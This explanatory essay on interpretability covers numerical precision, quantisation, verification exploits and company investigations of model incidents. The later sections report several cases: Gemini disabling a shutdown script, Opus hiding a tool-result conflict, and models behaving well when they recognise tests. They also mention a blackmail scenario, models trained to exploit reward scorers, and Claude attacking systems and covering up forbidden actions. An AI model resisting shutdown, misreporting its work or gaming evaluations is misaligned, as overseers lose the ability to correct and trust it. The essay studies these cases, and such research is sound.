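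Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this spacing makes the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depend on the order of addition. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is more than halfway from 1 to the next BF16 number and rounds up to 1.0078. If we start with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same answer, though other sums depend on the order even in FP32.

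A neuron in a large model adds up thousands of products. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) often splits this sum into parts and then adds the partial sums, so how it splits the sum affects the result.

### The same prompt, different text

With random sampling switched off, a language model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) tested this by running a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

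Horace He argues that a model's answers to the same prompt vary because batch size varies. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits the sums differently depending on how many there are, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how busy the server is. When Horace He replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, at least on this kind of server. Yuan and colleagues give another common explanation, that the parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order and the additions follow that order. Horace He disputes this because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time, and a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation in which the order of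 finishing matters.

Yuan and colleagues measured how far such differences can spread. They ran four models, with random sampling off, on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The most sensitive was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek:

| Measurement across the 12 set-ups | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy on 30 competition problems | 9.15 percentage points | 0 |
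| Average standard deviation of answer length on those problems | About 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| Share of answers that diverged on a larger set of maths problems | Over 90% | 2.2% |

Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the first figure corresponds to about three problems. The answers diverged where two tokens were almost tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% on another. The chosen word becomes part of the model's input, so a long chain of reasoning can develop differently from there.

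These differences are compatible with a single learned algorithm for the forward pass. An explanation that predicts a clear winner among the next tokens should hold on any of the 12 set-ups, but one that predicts the winner of a near-tie may not. Explanations of a whole solution are less secure, because the model may write different solutions on different machines and a single run shows only one of them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out that reproducibility across precisions can matter for audit trails, where someone has to replay exactly what a model did.

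### Fewer bits, same mechanism?

Companies often store each of a model's weights in far fewer than 16 bits to save memory, a practice called quantisation. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the weight with the largest magnitude in a group sets the scale, and every other weight is rounded to the nearest of 15 evenly spaced levels. If the largest weight is 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart, so 0.32 becomes 0.3 and −0.04 becomes 0.

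Quantised models usually keep most of their test performance. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) also found little change in some rough internal measurements. In the first layer of one model, for example, 23.35% of the neurons were inactive on all the test data at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. But these counts don't show whether the remaining neurons still have the same functions.

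Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether individual features survive quantisation. Duan applied a sparse autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B, unchanged, to quantised versions of the model. A feature "survived" if its activations correlated above 0.9 with the original ones on the same text. The table compares survival with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

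| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

The 7-bit model predicted text better than the original even though almost a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. However, at 6 bits every feature still had a correlation of at least 0.5, and the damage fell mainly on features that were never strongly active. Among the quarter of features with the highest peak activations, 92% survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. Autoencoder features are also only one way to divide up the activations, so a changed feature doesn't necessarily mean a changed algorithm.

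Interventions give more direct evidence about the algorithm. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared fact recall in 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using a more careful rounding method than Duan's. On questions that only the 16-bit model answered correctly, they patched its activations into the 4-bit model. Patching the early layers at the last token of the subject's name substantially raised the probability of the right answer. Ablations also showed that both models depended on the same places. The 4-bit model therefore seems to use the same pathway with a noisier signal.

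In the 2-bit model, by contrast, accuracy fell to zero and the mechanism failed too. Patching at the subject's name had almost no effect, and over 30% of the signals that switch neurons on or off had the wrong sign. The most active neurons were mostly different from those in the original model.

Even at 4 bits, rounding can remove part of the signal rather than act like added noise. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded activations rather than weights. With well-chosen settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on questions of fact fell by 10% to 23%. Models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that no other tested model could recall as one that all of them could. When a few very large activations set the rounding scale, many small ones became zero. This deleted part of the signal, so it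 damaged the models' ability to look things up in the prompt far more than random noise of the same size did.

A score can also stay high because other components compensate for the damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the indirect-object task, in which a model must choose "Anna" over "Ben". In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they applied a deliberately crude 4-bit rounding to ten heads that support the right name. The heads' contribution to that name's lead fell by 1.70 points, but the lead itself fell by only 0.54. They then compared model sizes by ablating enough heads to remove 0.5 points of contribution. The smallest model compensated fully, while the largest, with 12 billion parameters, still lost 0.38 points. A small model's tolerance of compression is therefore weak evidence that a large one will tolerate it.

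Patching can identify components that are decisive for a model's answer, but it can't show where precision is needed, because a decisive component can still tolerate rounding well. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested whether restoring precision in the layers patching identified would repair the damage from quantisation in nine models. Patching identified the first and last layers as the places where the computation happened. Raising these from 4 to 8 bits recovered at most 13% of the lost performance in six of the models. In eight of the nine, recovering three-quarters of the loss required restoring precision in roughly half of all layers.

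In *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025), keeping a small share of task-relevant weights at 16 bits nearly doubled a 2-bit model's score on a set of maths problems. This result is compatible with Hu and Ramachandran's, despite the apparent conflict, because they restored whole layers and did not test protecting individual weights.

*PAHQ* (2025) reports that automated circuit discovery stops working under simple 8-bit rounding because too many small activations become zero. It proposes keeping high precision for the component under test and lowering it elsewhere.

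A circuit found in a 16-bit model is a reasonable first guess about a 4-bit version, particularly if the circuit's signals are strong. Anyone relying on the finding should repeat the interventions on the version in use, not just compare scores.

### When the quirks do the computing

In all these cases, rounding interferes with an algorithm we can describe without mentioning rounding. But in two well-known experiments, the computation depended on properties of the machine that the usual description leaves out.

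*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), presented at a conference in 1996, describes a circuit evolved on a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. This is hard because a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat about every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond, respectively. A computer started with 50 random wirings, tested each on the real chip, and bred new ones from the best. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task without visible errors.

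Thompson then looked for cells that the circuit didn't need by holding their outputs constant, which is a kind of ablation. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit perform worse. Performance dropped sharply for one such cell, even though the result it computed wasn't sent to any other cell. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

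The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved but began to make errors outside it. When Thompson loaded the same wiring into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Someone with only the wiring diagram would have discarded cells that the circuit needed, and could not have explained in terms of logic gates why those cells mattered.

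OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes the second experiment. A layer without a nonlinear function such as ReLU can only form weighted sums and add constants. In exact arithmetic, a stack of such layers is equivalent to one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

On a chip, the sum of numbers close to zero can depend on the order in which they are added. Let m be the smallest positive normal number in FP32, about 10⁻³⁸. Some software replaces any result smaller in magnitude than m with 0. The sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m should be 1.9m. If we add the first two numbers first, we get 0.9m, which becomes 0, and adding m gives m. If we add the last two first, we get −0.6m, which also becomes 0, so the total is 2.5m. This cutoff acts as a nonlinear function after each operation, much as ReLU does.

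OpenAI scaled a network's activations down to this range and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary gradient descent can't exploit the cut-off, because it calculates gradients as if the arithmetic were exact. OpenAI therefore used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and measure how they affect performance. The network got 96.7% of the test digits right, compared with 92% for the same design trained by gradient descent.

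Rounding was part of this network's learned algorithm. We can describe that algorithm without referring to a particular chip if we include the rule "replace numbers smaller than m with 0". Any machine that follows the same rounding rules will run it, but the network would lose its main nonlinearity on a machine that keeps those small numbers. No comparable rule is known for Thompson's circuit, which depended on the physics of one piece of silicon.

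### Why language models can change chips

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains that the company serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and holds all three to "strict equivalence standards". On Google's chips, some steps compared next-token probabilities in 16 bits and others in 32 bits. As a result, the steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was dropped from consideration. Anthropic treated this as a bug and later moved some of the operations to 32 bits.

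If Claude's abilities depended on quirks of one chip, as the tone circuit's did, moving it to another would damage them. Claude works on all three, which is good evidence that we can describe its algorithm without mentioning the chip. Engineers adjust the software until the outputs agree closely enough, so the evidence isn't independent of their work. But they do this by carrying out the same mathematical operations on each chip, which wouldn't be enough if the model relied on anything else. Training also makes such reliance unlikely, because the gradients don't reflect the effects that OpenAI's network exploited.

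This argument is incomplete because all three kinds of chip use similar number formats. If a model depended on something those formats share, moving it between chips would not reveal the dependence. Running the model in a more precise format is a better test of whether it depends on rounding. The tests would also have to be sensitive enough to detect faults. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the faults that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

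### What we can infer in each direction

If we know the chip, we know which number formats are available and how large the rounding errors can be. These facts limit the possible algorithms, as in the theorems about what a transformer can compute at a given precision. They don't identify which algorithm a network uses, because the same GPU can run a network that sorts lists and one that writes poetry.

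The same algorithm can run on many kinds of chip (multiple realisation), so we can usually infer even less about the chip from the algorithm. We can infer more only when the algorithm needs something unusual from the hardware. For example, if OpenAI's digit network performs as reported, the arithmetic it runs on must discard very small numbers.

Mathematical proofs need particular care because many assume exact real numbers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem about alignment maps, for instance, uses uncountably many real numbers, which no chip can store. The assumption matters more when a proof is supposed to guarantee safety. Software called a verifier can prove that no small change to an image will alter a network's answer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct images that break such guarantees, which is possible because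 the proof assumes exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers.

An attacker could also design a network to exploit differences in numerical precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A network that contains this sum could behave well in a 64-bit verifier and badly on a 32-bit chip.

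Proofs about a network can allow for rounding. The verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) replaces each result with a range that is certain to contain the exact value. This accounts for the verifier's own rounding, but the deployed network may add numbers in a different order or at a different precision, which requires a separate allowance. Suppose we have proved that the right answer's score leads every other score by at least 0.5, and that rounding on the chip can change any score by at most 0.1. In the worst case, the right score falls by 0.1 and a rival's rises by 0.1, so the lead is still at least 0.3 and the guarantee holds. If rounding could change each score by 0.3, the proof would no longer guarantee the answer. In a deep network, worst-case errors add up across layers and can easily exceed the lead, even if the actual errors are tiny.

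## Evidence from investigations of models in use

In most experiments on language models, researchers choose a task, such as identifying indirect objects, and look for the mechanism behind it. Companies that release models often have to start instead with behavior that they didn't intend and nobody can explain. Their investigators have no correct answer to check theirs against, so they have to work out what rival explanations predict and test those predictions.

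### Gemini and the shutdown script

In 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to be protecting itself (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Gemini had to solve a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, using a command to request each new one. The instructions warned that one of these requests would shut it down before it had finished the series. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which was also in the terminal. Models sometimes resisted even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down".

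Gemini might have had a drive for self-preservation, or it might have received conflicting instructions. The team began with the easiest method, reading Gemini's written reasoning, which pointed to conflicting instructions. When the researchers then told Gemini that the shutdown took absolute priority over the maths, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

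This result is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, which should have persisted under a clearer prompt. The evidence doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning accurately described the computation, because the researchers changed the prompt and observed the behaviour. But a weak tendency to avoid shutdown that a firm order could override would have produced the same result. The experiment also doesn't show how the network weighs one instruction against another.

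### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic traced the cause.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the vector. Training reduces the error

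‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖².

The NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text stayed readable because the researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text and then penalised large departures from that style.

In one conversation, the user's mention of vodka doesn't seem to have triggered the switch to Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before Opus used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

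The descriptions suggested that Opus was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English on very weak evidence. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

This is better evidence than a plausible description, because the faulty examples existed independently of the NLA. Retraining without them would show whether they caused the switching. However, the finding mainly concerns the training data. It provides little evidence about the learned algorithm, such as which cues Opus used to guess a user's native language or how it combined them.

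### The calculation that Opus trusted

Anthropic also noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from tools. In one test, Opus had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

Opus might have planned to deceive the user, or it might have relied on its own calculation. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. They then made an attribution graph, in which "ends in 91" features that were active while Opus read the problem influenced the final answer more than the "ends in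 92" feature from the tool's output did.

Both methods trace 491 to the same source. The evidence that Opus had no plan to deceive is weaker, because it depends on the earlier descriptions not mentioning one. The NLA reads only one layer, and its reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variance, so a plan could be present without appearing in the descriptions. Neither method explains why Opus failed to mention the conflict, which is what would worry a user.

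NLAs also produce made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's output included a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable. They could check these claims against the text, but had no such check for claims about what the model was "thinking".

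### Recognising a test

When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model might have been better behaved, or it might have recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a vector associated with being evaluated and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the case as an example of a simple method beating more complex ones.

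The experiment shows that the perfect score depended on something the vector affects. The 8% rate of misaligned behaviour is for a model with altered activations, so we can't take it as the rate in ordinary use. To attribute the change to evaluation awareness in particular, we also need a control that subtracts unrelated vectors of the same size.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same kind of recognition in Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Opus didn't blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

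To measure how common this was, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of them indicated a test. If each description independently had a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a test, this rule would flag about 40% of ordinary conversations. It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged real tests more often, and rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered the rate.

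These results have another explanation. The verbaliser began as a copy of Opus, so it may be able to recognise a contrived plot from whatever the activation contains about the text, even if Opus itself did not. Powerful probes have the same problem. Making the scenario more realistic doesn't separate the two explanations, because under either one the verbaliser would be less likely to describe the scenario as contrived.

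Intervening on Opus itself can help to separate them, and the researchers did this for a different belief. They asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited versions back into vectors, and added the difference to Opus's activations at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is evidence that Opus used the information about the reward, though its behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

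### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a simpler readout that gives a list of single words instead of a description.

It builds on an older method called the logit lens. After the last layer, a transformer multiplies a token's vector (its residual stream) by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which is often a poor assumption for early layers.

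The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier vector into the coordinates of the last layer. To find the translation for a layer, the researchers measure how a small change in its vector at one token affects the final vectors at that token and every later one. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final vector at t′) / ∂(this layer's vector at t), for all t′ ≥ t.

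For a layer's vector h, the readout is

softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the model's own output matrix, norm is its usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

The averaging separates a concept from what the model does with it in one text. Suppose a small push along some direction changes two scores as follows:

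| Word | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" | +3 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| "eight" | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The lens associates this direction with "spider" but not with "eight", even though the model may be using it in the first text to work out how many legs a spider has. The lens can also miss a direction that has strong but opposite effects in different texts, because those effects can cancel out in the average.

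When Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In other examples, the lens picked out a prompt injection (instructions hidden in search results) and a bug in code the model was reading. Anthropic also tried it on two models it had trained to misbehave. The readouts included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code.

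*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a reason to expect such readouts. If a model solves a problem in several steps, the result of each step has to pass through the residual stream to reach later layers. If the model stores these results as directions, a linear readout should be able to find them. This argument doesn't imply that every intermediate result corresponds to a word.

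Several properties of the lens limit what we can conclude from its word lists. It ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, so some word always comes first, even if the activation contains nothing the model could put into words. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they mainly show the next word. The basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token. The vocabulary also has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so many different combinations of word directions can produce the same activation. Anthropic keeps only combinations of a few words with positive weights, and describes the number of words it allows as somewhat arbitrary.

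The readout also depends on how the researchers take the average. The lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, and *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that more data and four other checks didn't change this. The improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate translation to each, and combines the translations with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. This version was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, so a word missing from the original lens's readout is weak evidence that the concept is missing from the model.

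Interventions can support a stronger claim. Researchers can swap an activation's coordinates along two word directions and leave the rest of it unchanged. If swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs in the answer from eight to six, that is good evidence that the model used the animal as an intermediate step, but it doesn't show how the model got from the animal to the number. In Anthropic's alignment tests, removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes led to malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. With all the word directions suppressed, a model struggled with more complex reasoning but could still write fluently and understand its input, so much of its computation lies outside what the lens can read.

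### How much understanding is enough

None of these investigations required a complete account of a network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer models. It now judges its methods by "proxy tasks", practical problems with measurable results that stand in for a larger goal. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

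The team's best argument comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 reducing their reconstruction error, but couldn't say what the reduction made possible. It learned more from practical tests, in which the autoencoders often did worse than simpler methods. Without such tests, researchers can easily assume that a better score means they understand the model better. The team accepts that these tests can mislead too. A lie detector that only picks up explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do well on a benchmark and miss a model that plans its deception carefully.

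Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also gives a reason for studying activations that did not apply to DeepMind's Gemini inquiry. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the model's reasoning was enough to form the right hypothesis about Gemini, but it may not be enough for later models.

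*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach rewards whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it produces understanding. It cites NLAs as a tool that is neither useful nor a source of understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbaliser can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. The language-switching case is evidence that NLAs can be useful, but it doesn't answer the objection about understanding.

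*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of completely understanding a model by comparing it to debugging software. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to inspect the whole program and discover several false assumptions at once. The strongest argument for this goal is that if we know why a safety method works, we are more likely to know when it will stop working on future models. For example, subtracting a vector helped with Sonnet 4.5, but this alone doesn't tell us whether the same method will work on a model with a different design.

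The essay also describes progress. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the layers of neurons. Researchers who trained new models with sparse connections have explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, these models were built to be easy to interpret, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

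One critic replied that answering even a single question with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make this difficult in practice. A supporter argued that readouts are also limited, because a developer who trains a model to produce harmless readouts may teach it to hide the harmful computation. Complete understanding might be harder to evade, though nobody has yet achieved it in a large model.

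Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises well must contain an explanation. This is a philosophical reason to think that there is something for interpretability methods to find. They conjecture that people can also understand this explanation, an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They also point out that explaining a model may not be enough to explain a system that combines it with tools, repeated runs or other models. The incidents that companies now investigate often involve such systems.

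AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) rejects the assumption that there must be an explanation people can grasp. It argues that if a paragraph could capture what a leading model does with terabytes of weights, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The essay also criticises the field's record, citing DeepMind researchers who spent months finding components behind one behaviour in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

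*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to such criticism with examples of useful results. For instance, the discovery of induction heads helped engineers design better alternatives to transformers. This shows that the research has practical value, but not that anyone can explain a whole model.

The argument about size is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, since most of the weights may have little to do with that behaviour. AI Frontiers recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons without first breaking them down into mechanisms. Lindsey's team did much the same when it subtracted a vector from Sonnet 4.5, so the sceptics and the pragmatists differ more in terminology than in method.

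### From a successful prediction to an algorithm

A successful prediction supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations made it less likely. Suppose researchers had a 90% chance of finding the faulty translations if these caused the language switching, and a 5% chance if something else did. Finding them would multiply the odds that they were the cause by 18. In the Gemini case, the model would be expected to obey a clear order whether the explanation was conflicting instructions or a weak tendency to avoid shutdown, so its obedience hardly changes the odds between those two.

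The same reasoning applies to claims about algorithms. If subtracting a vector changes a model's behaviour, we can rule out any algorithm in which that vector has no effect. Many others remain, and the vector may even act through a dormant pathway. A developer who only wants to repair a fault may have no reason to run further interventions to rule out more algorithms, because finding the bad training data is enough.

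A practical success also covers only a limited range of inputs. A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether every small group of inputs might have its own valid explanation, with no single explanation valid for all inputs. Nobody has ruled this out for a large language model. People keep giving a released model new kinds of input, so an explanation of one incident needs new tests before anyone uses it to explain another.
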